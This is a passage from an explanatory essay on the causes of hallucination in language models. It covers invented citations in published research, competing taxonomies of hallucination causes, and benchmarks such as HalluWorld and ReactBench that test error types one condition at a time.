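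The error needs both a misleading prompt and a network that copies from it. One could attribute all 56.5 percentage points to the prompt and 53.3 of the same points to the heads. These shares add up to nearly twice the total, so the errors can't be divided into one percentage for the input level and another for the model level.

People usually call the unusual condition the cause. They blame a fire on the match and not on the oxygen, because there is always oxygen. False premises are more like the oxygen, because users often have mistaken beliefs, and someone who has miscounted the flowers needs the right number. On that reading, the cause is the model's failure to check the premise against the picture or its own knowledge.

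That reading works less well when the input lacks the answer. If a chart is missing, an access card is illegible or a user has not said which of two bridges they mean, no improvement to the model can supply the information. A better model would ask for it, which prevents the hallucination but leaves the user without an answer. In these cases, the problem at the input level is one that only the user can fix. In the counting and colour tests, by contrast, the picture contained the right answer, so a model that relied on it would have needed nothing more from the user.

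Because the prompt can trigger hallucination, users can reduce the risk by changing what they ask. "How many flowers are there?" is safer than "Describe the four flowers", and a request for a card number in a fixed format should allow "not legible" as an answer. Checking that a file has uploaded also helps. Hallucination rates were lower under hostile prompts, but the reduction varied between models and may reflect blanket refusals, so being rude to the model is a poor strategy. The main limit of this advice is that users can't remove a false premise they believe.

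Developers therefore have reason to take responsibility for these errors. Some fixes don't require a better model. An ordinary program can check whether the attachments mentioned in a prompt arrived, and a form that the model fills in can include an "unknown" box. Training on deliberately damaged requests worked well for missing charts, but the modest result on AbstentionBench suggests that false premises need separate training. Disabling the copying heads is a cruder fix because users often want a model to accept what they tell it. For example, if a user has counted the cats in a blurry photograph more reliably than the model can, the model will make more mistakes by ignoring the user's number.

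## All four levels at once: invented references in research papers

Researchers who study misleading prompts can reword the prompt or disable part of the network and see whether the error goes away, but a reader who finds an error in a published paper usually can't run these tests, because they have only the error. Invented references are unusually easy to measure, because anyone can check whether a title exists. Causes at all four levels can contribute to them.

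### How many invented references reach print

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Most of the papers were preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. The rest were a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal papers.

To separate invented references from typing errors, Zhao, Wang and colleagues used a program to look up each title in two large indexes of research papers. It accepted a match if the two titles differed by at most three single-character edits, if one began or ended with the other, or if the differences came to no more than a tenth of their combined length. About 95% of the references matched. For the others, a language model removed items that weren't academic works and corrected badly extracted titles, and the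 program searched again. Finally, they checked the remaining titles on Google Scholar and accepted a title if the paper itself was listed or if at least three other works cited it.

Some real references fail all these tests, for instance because someone translated the title. Zhao, Wang and colleagues therefore did not label any single reference as invented. They took the share of unmatched references before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the normal level of error, and attributed only the later increase to language models. If $u_0$ is the earlier share and $\epsilon_t$ the increase by time $t$, the probability that an unmatched reference from that time is a hallucination is

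$$p_t=\frac{\epsilon_t}{u_0+\epsilon_t}$$

Suppose 0.3% of references were unmatched before ChatGPT and 0.7% are now. The increase is 0.4 percentage points, so about 57% of today's unmatched references are probably hallucinations. To check the estimates, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection, and their results broadly agreed.

| Collection | Main fields | Papers checked | Invented references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
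|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine, biology | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The PubMed Central number only makes sense if it is scaled up from the sample to the whole library. The headline estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 is also partly projected, because the data end in August and the researchers extended the growth curve to December.

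Rates were markedly higher in the social sciences and computer science than in other fields. Across arXiv's subfields, the rate correlated with estimated AI use in writing (r = 0.44), which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Most affected papers contained a few invented references among many real ones.

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that AI search tools and research assistants had begun to supply references by then. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that a group led by Maxim Topaz found the same timing in biomedical journals and attributed it to the delay between submission and publication. That delay can't explain the rise on arXiv, where authors post papers without waiting for a journal.

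The two groups disagree much more about the number of invented references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that Topaz's group found 4,046 in about 2.5 million biomedical papers, and that the share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate twice as many invented references for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Topaz's group counted individual references it had identified as fabricated, while the larger figure is a statistical excess. The evidence is therefore stronger for the growth in invented references than for their number.

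A checking program's errors can easily outnumber the invented references. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) put the rate of invented references at 17% in surveys of research on language models. A second audit, using reference lists taken from the source files of 50 surveys, found a rate of about 0.14%. Zhao, Wang and colleagues subtracted the program's earlier error rate, which protects against this mistake as long as that rate stays the same.

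Their method cannot identify which references were invented by a model, or by which model. It also accepts a real title with the wrong authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes a reference in computing education that credited a real paper to a group of prominent scholars who had not written it. A title search also cannot detect when a real paper does not support the claim it is cited for, an error that Zhao, Wang and colleagues consider more common.

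### A paper that Ben Williamson never wrote

In late 2025, the education researcher Ben Williamson, who edits a journal, received a manuscript that cited a 2021 article of his called "Education governance and datafication". In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) explains that he never wrote the article, though he works on these subjects and has published in the journal named. A web search found a second version of the reference, dated 2022, with a different journal and with Nelli Piattoeva, who has written other work with Williamson, as co-author.

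In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) found that the version with both names had 43 citations on Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a person may have created the reference by misremembering a title or merging two real papers. Tay adds that these papers come from very poor sources and that the dates may be wrong. A paper published in 2019 could not have cited an article dated 2021 or 2022 unless an earlier version was in circulation.

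This reference has 43 citations, so it would probably have passed the Google Scholar step in Zhao, Wang and colleagues' procedure, which requires only three. Their estimate therefore misses some of the most-cited invented references.

Nobody has established where the reference came from. The diagnosis below assumes that a chatbot without web access produced it for an author who needed a source.

### World level: how often other papers cite the real work

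The chatbot couldn't have learned anything about the invented article, but it could have learned about the real work on the subject, including a 2019 publication by Williamson and Piattoeva and a 2020 book chapter. If these appear only rarely in the training text, they are hard to learn, much like birthdays that appear once. If there is a world-level cause, chatbots should invent more references on subjects where papers are few or seldom cited.

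Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. Of the 100 references, 15 were correct, 68 matched a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper. Among the real papers, the accuracy of the details correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of the number of citations. Accuracy began to rise quickly at around 90 citations, and above about 1,250 the model tended to reproduce references almost word for word. The model learned titles and first authors before journals and page numbers, and its accuracy on the year hardly depended on citations.

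Citation count is only a proxy for how often a reference appears in training text, and the correlation leaves out the 17 invented references because a paper that doesn't exist has no citation count. Linardon and colleagues varied the topic instead, in an experiment summarised in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026). GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder, but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

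### Model level: real parts in a new combination

A network that lacks a suitable paper may build a reference from parts of real ones. The Williamson reference is consistent with this, since its author, journals and subjects are all real. Niimi found that another invented reference, about a marketing method, combined author names, the start of a title and a journal name from different real publications.

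Frequent exposure doesn't always prevent this. GPT-4.1 gave the right authors for a generative adversarial networks paper that had been cited 19,612 times, but mixed its title with the wording of a survey. Niimi suggests that similar, well-known entries interfere with each other. A familiar author's name may also switch off a model's tendency to decline to answer, as in the Karpathy example, though confirming that would require tracing the network as it wrote the reference.

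Naser tested ten models on four academic fields and scored each of 69,557 references from 0 to 100 for its similarity to a real publication. References below 80 counted as hallucinated, which gave an overall rate of 42%. But more than half of these scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser had another model look up 75 references in that range, 71 turned out to be real. With the cut-off at 65, the overall rate falls to 17%:

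| Model | References given | Hallucinated, cut-off at 80 | Hallucinated, cut-off at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The observer chooses the cut-off, and that choice changes the rate more than most differences between models do. Of the references scoring below 65, about three-quarters were close to a real title and only one in seven resembled nothing in the databases, which supports the idea of recombination. The models received identical prompts, so the differences between them must come from the models or their training data.

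### Input level: a request that demands references

Naser also asked the models about the same subjects without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 responses contained any. Naser concludes that prompts induce these hallucinations and that they are not intrinsic to the models. The experiment doesn't support attributing them to the prompt rather than the model, because a response without references cannot contain a false one, and some models invented far more than others when asked for references. The error depends on both the prompt and the model, as with the miscounted waterlilies.

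A more informative comparison changed only a few words of the prompt. When the models were asked for "recent and influential" references, 74.1% failed the stricter test, compared with 55.0% for "seminal and foundational" ones. All ten models did worse on recent work. Both figures are well above the overall rate of 42%, so they evidently cover only some of the prompts. However, the wording also changed which papers fit the request. Recent papers are rarer in training text, or missing from it, so part of this effect belongs to the world level.

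Niimi's prompt required five papers per topic in a fixed format, with no explanation. GPT-4.1 could leave a detail blank but could not list fewer than five papers. Repeating the experiment with permission to list fewer would show how many of the 17 invented references came from that requirement.

### Observer level: authors, reviewers and courts

The invented reference could reach Williamson only because an author submitted it without looking for the article. He noticed it because the name was his own, which is also how Illingworth noticed the invented 27%. Other readers would have had little reason to suspect it. Readers tend to trust text that looks right, and CIDRAP reports that the fake references in biomedical papers suited their topic, followed the correct format and named real researchers.

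Comparing papers' references before and after a stage of review shows how many invented ones the reviewers catch. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not routinely examine reference lists. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that were later published in journals, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

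Reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, also missed 100 invented references in 53 accepted papers. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). Each reference had several details wrong, as *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) notes, so a reviewer who looked one up would have had a good chance of catching it. The sample includes only references that reviewers missed, so it doesn't show how many they caught.

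Observers may also have contributed to the invention itself, by rewarding guesses in training, but the printed reference contains no evidence of that.

Lawyers make the same mistake in court filings. Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, typically invented citations. Vaquill (2026) reports that it contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. The count can rise because lawyers submit more invented material or because judges and opponents check more often.

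### Matching the remedy to the level

Search is the natural remedy for missing knowledge. Tay describes a design in which the system retrieves documents from a curated database and the model cites them only by identifier. An ordinary program then checks that each identifier exists and replaces it with the stored reference. This nearly eliminates invented references, although the model can still misstate what a document says.

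Searching the open web is less reliable. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about the Williamson and Piattoeva article, it searched, answered that the article was real and pointed to a journal page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes found a post exposing the fake, but its answers varied with the wording of the question. Here the invented reference became an input-level cause of new errors. In law, tools that retrieve documents still hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), though that figure includes errors other than invented cases. None of these results comes from giving one model the same requests with and without search, which would test the effect of search directly.

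At the model level, the remedy is to train models to decline. In Naser's results, with the cut-off at 65, GPT-4o-mini gave 1,305 hallucinated references and GPT-5-mini gave 331, about a quarter as many. But GPT-5-mini also listed only 3,224 real references, compared with GPT-4o-mini's 6,519, which fits its readiness to decline on SimpleQA. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of training. Newer models are also not always better, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than its predecessor at both cut-offs.

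Users can allow the model to return fewer references or none, and they can ask more than once and keep only the references that recur. In Naser's tests, 88.9% of the references that a model gave in at least two of three attempts were real by the stricter test, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. This filter probably also discards real papers that few people cite, since models reproduce those less reliably. A repeated reference may still be invented, as was "Education governance and datafication", a title that has recurred in many papers.

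Authors and journals should check references automatically before peer review, as Topaz's group recommends. Because invented references are rare, even an accurate program will raise many false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of invented references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. Among 100,000 references of which 0.27% are invented, it would flag about 257 invented references and 997 real ones, so only one flag in five would be right. An editor would have to look up each flagged title, but that is still much less work than looking up all 100,000. The program also needs an index that lists only works the index can identify. Google Scholar is unsuitable because it creates entries for papers it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and some of those papers may be invented.

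### What the printed reference leaves open

Williamson could be certain that the article did not exist and that the manuscript's author had therefore never read it. The mixture of real names and journals suggests a language model, but people also merge papers in memory. At least four different histories could have put the same line in the manuscript:

- A chatbot without search composed it from fragments of real references.
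- A chatbot with search copied it from a web page.
- The author copied it from another paper's reference list.
- The author misremembered a real article.

Training a model to decline might have prevented the first, but would not have prevented the third. Checking references against a reliable index would have caught all four, so catching an invented reference this way would not show which one had happened.

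Asking the author may not settle the matter either. Retraction Watch reports that 12 of the 14 references in a medical article did not exist. The author said the list was an error and sent a replacement, which contained more nonexistent sources, and then sent a list of real ones.

A saved conversation would be far more useful, because it would show the model, the prompt and any search results. An investigator could then repeat the request with search switched on, or with permission to return nothing, and see whether the model still invented a reference. Without such records, large samples provide the best evidence of a cause. People misremembered titles before 2022 too, and there is no evidence that their memories got worse in mid-2024. Zhao, Wang and colleagues can therefore attribute most of the increase to language models, but they cannot tell whether a model invented any particular reference.

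## Rival classifications and attempts to separate the causes

Most researchers who survey hallucination sort its causes by stage of the model's life cycle, not by model, observer, world and input. Others separate the prompt from the model, or how an error is produced from how readers receive it. A newer approach is to reword the question many times and see whether the error goes away.

### Data, training and inference

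*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard version of the lifecycle approach. It places each cause under data, training or inference, when the finished model generates text. Data causes include misinformation, such as the common claim that Edison invented the light bulb, and facts the model lacks because they are rare, too recent or in books that copyright keeps out of the training text. Training causes include fine-tuning that always requires an answer, and human ratings that favour agreement with the user. Inference causes include the random draw of each token and failures to combine facts the model has stored.

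*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) keeps the three stages and lists ten causes, each with a trigger that exposes it. For example, biased training data may do no visible harm until someone asks in Arabic about food or drink and the model suggests ravioli or whiskey.

The two surveys use the same stages but sometimes assign an error to different ones. Huang and colleagues treat a wrong answer about a fact the model never learned as a data problem. Lamba and colleagues treat answers that go beyond the training data, such as a population figure for Atlantis, as an inference problem. Both choices are defensible, because the data lacked the fact and the model answered anyway.

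They also emphasise opposite risks in how a program picks each token. Huang and colleagues warn that more randomness lets improbable tokens through, while Lamba and colleagues warn that less randomness commits the program to a probable but wrong one. In the Tarnbeck bridge example, the network slightly favoured 1931 over the correct 1934, so a program that always took the most probable year would always be wrong, while a random draw would sometimes be right.

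Neither survey has a separate level for causes in the world, since both count missing facts as gaps in the data. Lamba and colleagues place vague and contradictory prompts under inference. Observers enter the classifications mainly through the ratings and instructions that developers use in training.

### Prompts, readers and human minds

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) treats the prompt as its own category of cause, alongside the data and the model. Of the 21 specific causes in Cossio's summary, 14 belong to the model, four to the data and three to the prompt. These counts are a poor guide to importance, because they depend on how finely one divides each category. Cossio discusses readers in a separate chapter, which covers habits such as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. On this view, readers can catch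 or miss an error but do not cause it.

*New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) devotes half of its scheme to readers. It borrows the terms "supply" and "demand" from communication research, where supply is how messages arise and demand is how people interpret them. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. The supply side of this error includes the satirical page and the system's failure to recognise it as satire. The demand side covers why a person might believe the story, and how groups and institutions might spread or correct it. Shao concedes that the two sides overlap when a user's vague prompt helps to produce the error.

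A fourth group of schemes compares models with people. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, base their classification on errors in human language processing. *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* (2025) has four types that apply to both humans and AI: perceptual, confabulatory, factual and contextual. Lamba and colleagues compare a model's missing or invented sources with source amnesia, in which a person remembers a fact but not where it came from. They offer such parallels to aid explanation and do not claim that models and people work alike, which is sensible because similar mistakes can have very different mechanisms.

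### Sorting errors by rewording the question

*HACK* sorts errors by whether the model holds the right answer and how certain it is of the wrong one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a similar division that needs no access to the model's internals. They ask the same question in many ways, varying the wording, the instructions and the randomness of the output without adding information. If the model got the original question wrong, they give it one of three labels:

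- Semantic illusion: at least one version gets the right answer.
- Expressed uncertainty: no version gets the right answer, but at least one gets a reply such as "I'm not sure".
- Confabulation: every version gets a confident wrong answer.

The name "semantic illusion" comes from a psychology experiment. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

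Kim and colleagues count semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, and define a hallucination as a confident incorrect response. Their labels do not always fit that definition. A question counts as a semantic illusion if the model replies "I don't know" to the original wording but answers one rewording correctly, even though it gave no false answer. A question does not count as a hallucination if the model gives a confident false answer to the original wording, never answers correctly, and expresses doubt about one rewording.

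Lucky guesses are another difficulty. Kim and colleagues tried 30 wordings with at least three instructions and five settings for randomness, which makes 450 combinations. A model that guessed a birthday at random each time would hit the right date at least once with a probability of

$$1-\left(\frac{364}{365}\right)^{450}\approx 71\%$$

The model would then seem to contain the date. Real models produce some dates more often than others and repeat answers, so the true risk is probably lower. With the ten versions that Kim and colleagues recommend for ordinary use, the risk is only about 3%.

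The researchers used the labels to evaluate 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, and found that the methods corrected semantic illusions much more often than confabulations. This is partly true by definition, because a semantic illusion is an error that some change of wording or settings can fix. A more informative result is that confabulations were the hardest errors to correct even when the researchers supplied outside knowledge.

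### Three errors in seven schemes

The table applies each scheme to the wrong birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, the sink that a model reported in a photograph of a toilet, and o3's answers about charts that OpenAI had removed. The papers that proposed the schemes do not classify these cases, and several entries are judgement calls.

| Scheme | Wrong birthday | Absent sink | Missing chart |
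|---|---|---|---|
| Four levels, read as causes | World, and model for answering anyway | Model | Input, and model for answering anyway |
| Huang and colleagues | Data: missing fact | Data or inference: habit outweighs the picture | Training: the model learned always to answer |
| Lamba and colleagues | Inference: answer beyond the training data | Data: bias, or inference: poor use of context | Inference: faulty prompt |
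| Cossio | Data or model: gap in knowledge | Model: a common pattern dominates | Prompt, or model: overconfidence |
| Shao | Supply | Supply | Supply and demand |
| Human analogies | Confabulation | Misperception | Suggestibility |
| Kim and colleagues | Confabulation, if no version gets the date | Semantic illusion, if some version gets "no sink" | Unclear, because the right reply is to decline |

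The schemes disagree most about the missing chart. Someone using Huang and colleagues' categories would look for a fault in o3's training and might not check whether the chart had arrived. Someone using Shao's could not distinguish the birthday error from the sink error, though correcting the first requires a missing fact and correcting the second requires better use of a picture.

### A reference world, a view and a rule for conflicts

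The category names also differ more than the categories themselves. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, finds that output that contradicts its source is labeled "conflict" in one dataset, "contradictory hallucination" in another and "unwanted intrinsic" in a third. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (revised 2026) tries to replace such lists with one definition.

Its opening example is a prompt stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asking where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, while one who works on factual questions might call it correct. To settle such cases, anyone who counts hallucinations has to specify three things:

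- The reference world $W$ is whatever counts as true for the task, such as a document, a photograph or the real world.
- The view $V$ is the part of that world that the model can see when it answers.
- The conflict policy $P$ determines which source prevails when two disagree.

Together, these determine a function $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ that marks each claim $c$ in an answer to prompt $x$ as true, false or unknown. If $C(y)$ is the set of claims in output $y$, the output is a hallucination when

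$$\exists\, c\in C(y):\; T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false}$$

A single false claim is enough to make an output a hallucination. In one of the paper's examples, a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and accurately describes the themes of his novels, but the prize went to Jon Fosse. The view was empty because the model had only its weights to rely on, but the reference world still contained the answer.

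Applied to the same three errors, the definition gives:

| Error | Reference world | What the model can see | Which source prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong birthday | The real world | None of it | Real records over the model's memory |
| Absent sink | The photograph | All of it | The photograph over expectations |
| Missing chart | The conversation, which contains no chart | All of it | What arrived over what the question implies |

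The choice of world matters most for the missing chart. If the reference world is the conversation, any description of the chart is false, but if it is the scientific paper OpenAI took the chart from, a lucky guess is true and does not count as a hallucination. To apply the definition, the tester must choose a reference world, but the definition does not specify which one.

Claims marked "unknown" need a similar decision. If a caption says that the couple in a holiday snapshot are on their honeymoon, the claim is unknown, and the formula covers only false claims. The paper's summarisation example avoids this problem with a rule that treats the source as a complete description of events, so anything the source omits is false. Without such a rule, many errors that researchers call extrinsic would no longer count as hallucinations. The authors acknowledge that hedged and unknown claims may need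 their own rules.

The definition covers much of the four-level scheme. The world and input levels correspond roughly to $W$ and $V$, and the observer who labels outputs is the person who chooses $W$, $P$ and how to split an answer into claims. At the model level, the error is a mismatch between the reference world and the model's representation of it.

The paper reserves "hallucination" for outputs that reflect a wrong picture of the world, and excludes two other kinds of failure. In a planning error, the model understands the situation but chooses a bad action. For example, a program that clicks a button that does not exist has hallucinated, while one that sees every button correctly but clicks the wrong one has made a planning error. In an incentive error, the model may be uncertain but answers confidently because training or the prompt encourages it to. The definition therefore leaves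 out errors that arise because an observer rewards guessing.

This second exclusion does not fit the formula. If a model confidently states a false birthday, the output counts as a hallucination under the formula whether the model had a wrong belief or was bluffing. The paper later allows that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements. To exclude incentive errors consistently, a tester would need evidence from inside the network, such as the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The formula is more useful without the exclusion, as a test of whether an output is a hallucination, and the cause can be investigated separately.

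The three components also help explain why some remedies work only for some tasks. Web search enlarges the view, so it helps when the missing piece is a published fact. Search helps much less when the model has to work out what a program will do, because no page states the answer.

### HalluWorld: changing one condition at a time

Largely the same team then built artificial worlds in which a program can check every answer against the truth. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) uses three settings: small grid worlds with doors, fire and floods (839 questions); chess (seven types of question, each asked about up to 50 positions); and records of an AI agent's work at the command line (529 questions).

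The questions fall into five categories. Perceptual questions are about something in view, and memory questions are about something the model has to track over time. Causal questions are about the results of an action, such as which squares will be under water after a few more steps. For some uncertainty questions, the right answer is that nobody can tell from the evidence. Compound questions require combining information from several places.

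The table shows the percentage of wrong answers for two of the strongest models in the test, both with extended reasoning switched on:

| Category | GPT-5.5: grid | GPT-5.5: chess | GPT-5.5: command line | Claude Opus 4.6: grid | Claude Opus 4.6: chess | Claude Opus 4.6: command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 22.7 | 9.5 |
| Memory | 5.9 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 10.2 |
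| Causal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 25.2 | 48.0 | 10.4 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1 | not tested | 23.1 | 3.4 | not tested | 39.4 |
| Compound | 2.7 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 9.4 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that hallucinations arise from qualitatively different failures. Within each setting, error rates do differ between categories. GPT-5.5 almost never misread the grid but got a quarter of the causal questions there wrong, its worst category. At the command line, it made almost no causal errors and did worst on uncertainty questions. A single weakness in causal reasoning would probably have shown up in both settings, so "causal" is likely to cover several different abilities. Some categories may also contain harder questions.

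Experiments that change one condition are better evidence. Reasoning at length reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's perceptual errors in the grid from 2.8% to 1.1% but raised its causal errors from 19.7% to 24.0%. These opposite effects are hard to explain if both kinds of error have the same cause. At the command line, though, more reasoning helped Sonnet in every category.

Liu and colleagues also changed what the models could read. In chess, they added a line of notation that described the position with two pieces swapped, but left the correct board in view. Wrong answers rose from 0.3% to 4.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 2.0% to 6.0% for o3. In one group of grid questions, Claude Opus 4.6 made more mistakes with an accurate notice board (42.0%) than without one (28.4%). A purely input-level account would not predict this increase, because the added information was correct.

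Comparisons between reasoning and ordinary models are less reliable because the reasoning models had 16,000 tokens for thinking, while the others had 256 for the whole answer. *HalluWorld* also covers only part of the four-level scheme. It reveals little about the world level, because rare facts hardly matter in an invented maze, or about the observer level, because a program marks the answers.

### ReactBench: one task for each suspected cause

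Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench*, started from causes instead of settings. They chose four suspected causes of errors about pictures and built a task for each, with 4,678 images and about 50,000 questions in all. (They also write of four levels of causes, but theirs are data, model, training and inference.)

To test whether models add objects that usually appear together, they edited one out, such as the wheels of a skateboard. To test whether general knowledge overrides the picture, they changed a familiar attribute, such as by giving a squirrel spiky quills instead of soft fur. In the third task, the model has to say what has changed between two versions of a picture, and in the fourth it has to count the objects in a crowded scene.

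They tested only models with public weights, first with a direct question and then with an instruction to reason step by step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in that order for three of them:

| Task | Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5VL-72B | LLaVA-v1.6-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object edited out | 64.5, then 58.9 | 55.6, then 47.2 | 29.3, then 43.8 |
| Attribute changed | 55.4, then 63.4 | 53.4, then 60.7 | 35.4, then 37.5 |
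| Two pictures compared | 73.5, then 63.5 | 62.1, then 50.5 | 27.3, then 34.0 |
| Objects counted | 66.9, then 58.3 | 63.3, then 54.9 | 38.0, then 33.1 |

For most models, reasoning helped with changed attributes and hurt counting and comparison. The failures again responded differently, but not quite as the design would suggest. Zhou and colleagues trace errors about missing objects and changed attributes to the same source, expectations that models learn in pretraining. Yet in the two Qwen models, reasoning made errors about missing objects more common and errors about changed attributes less common.

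A wrong answer in one of these tasks does not establish the cause the task is named after. A model might wrongly report wheels under the skateboard because skateboards have wheels, or because it cannot see the area clearly. Editing out an object that rarely appears with a skateboard would help distinguish these explanations, because the model should make fewer errors only if the first is correct.

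The wording of the question also affects accuracy. On average, models correctly answered 69.3% of questions about missing objects when the question included a reminder, such as that skateboards usually have wheels, but only 31.6% when it offered a false choice, such as whether there were wheels or chicken wings under the board. A false-choice question has a false premise, so this task, which is meant to measure a model-level habit, also measures an input-level cause.

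Zhou and colleagues then had a language model read the step-by-step reasoning behind wrong answers and assign each to a more specific cause. For changed attributes, it labelled 49.8% of the errors as blind assertions of common knowledge, and another 13.2% as cases where the tested model identified the odd feature but then rejected it. At most 5.1% of the errors in any task fitted none of the labels, so Zhou and colleagues suggest that their list covers most cases. But each task had three labels, all variants of the cause that the task was meant to test, and the labelling model had little alternative but to choose one. The labels also describe the written reasoning, which may differ from the computation that produced the answer.

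### Objections to the four levels

Critics of the four-level scheme can fairly object that its labels mix the causes of errors with the standards used to judge them. When the chatbot ignored the council page in its prompt, the page was the standard for judging its answer, but the likely cause of the error was the model. The best reply is to record both the standard and the cause.

Rival schemes also assign causes that the error alone can't establish. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (2026), a survey of errors about video, sorts them into mutually exclusive categories by whether visual evidence for the claim exists. If a video shows a person sitting down and the model reports that the person stood up, the error is a distortion. If no such movement is visible, it is a fabrication, which the survey attributes to learned expectations or other non-visual cues. Watching the video can confirm that the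 movement is missing, but the attribution is a guess, because the model might have misread a shadow.

The levels also overlap, since one error can have causes at all four. A defender can answer that this is not a flaw in the scheme, because errors really do have several causes. Lamba and colleagues allow a study to belong to several stages for the same reason. This reply works if people use the levels as a checklist, but not if they want to report that, say, 40% of errors are input-level. A checklist also needs its own test of whether two investigators who examine the same error choose the same levels.

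The observer level is the easiest to dispute as a cause, because a reader who believes a false date did not cause the chatbot to generate it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) partly answers this objection by pointing out that most classifications describe how a text relates to a reference but not how it relates to the reader. They give the same label to an error that a user notices and discounts and to one that a user acts on, although only the second does harm. This is a good reason to study readers, but it concerns the effects of hallucination, so a separate chapter like Cossio's would work just as well.

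Raters and test designers are more plausibly causes, because their judgements can shape later models. Huang and colleagues include this effect under training, but that category doesn't cover tests that a developer uses only to choose which finished model to release.

Errors that come from training data are the hardest to classify. Suppose a model states that Edison invented the light bulb because thousands of web pages do. The network learned its data well, the true history is neither rare nor unknowable, and the question was clear. The error belongs to the model level, which is defined to include training. But that level then covers both networks that misuse good data and networks that accurately reproduce bad data, and the two problems need different fixes.

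Shao's account of supply separates topics on which reliable human knowledge is lacking from topics on which good knowledge exists but the model has no access to it. Errors on the first kind of topic could be classed as world-level and errors on the second as model-level, because in the second case developers could in principle have collected better data. The Edison error would then clearly be model-level. However, a birthday printed in one obscure newspaper would also move to the model level, even though the model lacks it because it is rare. Copyrighted novels would remain a borderline case, since the text exists but developers may not be free to use it.

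### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

According to LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*, some software engineers and statisticians consider the word "hallucination" unreasonably anthropomorphic. Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024), in *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*, found 31 ways of defining it in 103 papers on language processing, only 44 of which gave an explicit definition. They also surveyed 171 researchers and practitioners. About 54% preferred "hallucination" or offered no alternative, and "fabrication" was the most popular replacement. About 12% linked hallucination to creativity, for instance in storytelling.

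Some respondents preferred "confabulation", a clinical term for false memories that a person produces without meaning to deceive. It avoids the suggestion that a model perceives things, but it still compares the model to a patient. Researchers have also begun to use it in incompatible ways. Kim and colleagues define a confabulation as an error that no rewording of the question corrects. *ReFACT* (2025), a test of scientific errors, uses the word for plausible text with subtle mistakes, such as the claim that mitochondria produce glucose. A model might correct that mistake when someone rephrases the question, in which case Kim and colleagues would call the mistake a semantic illusion.

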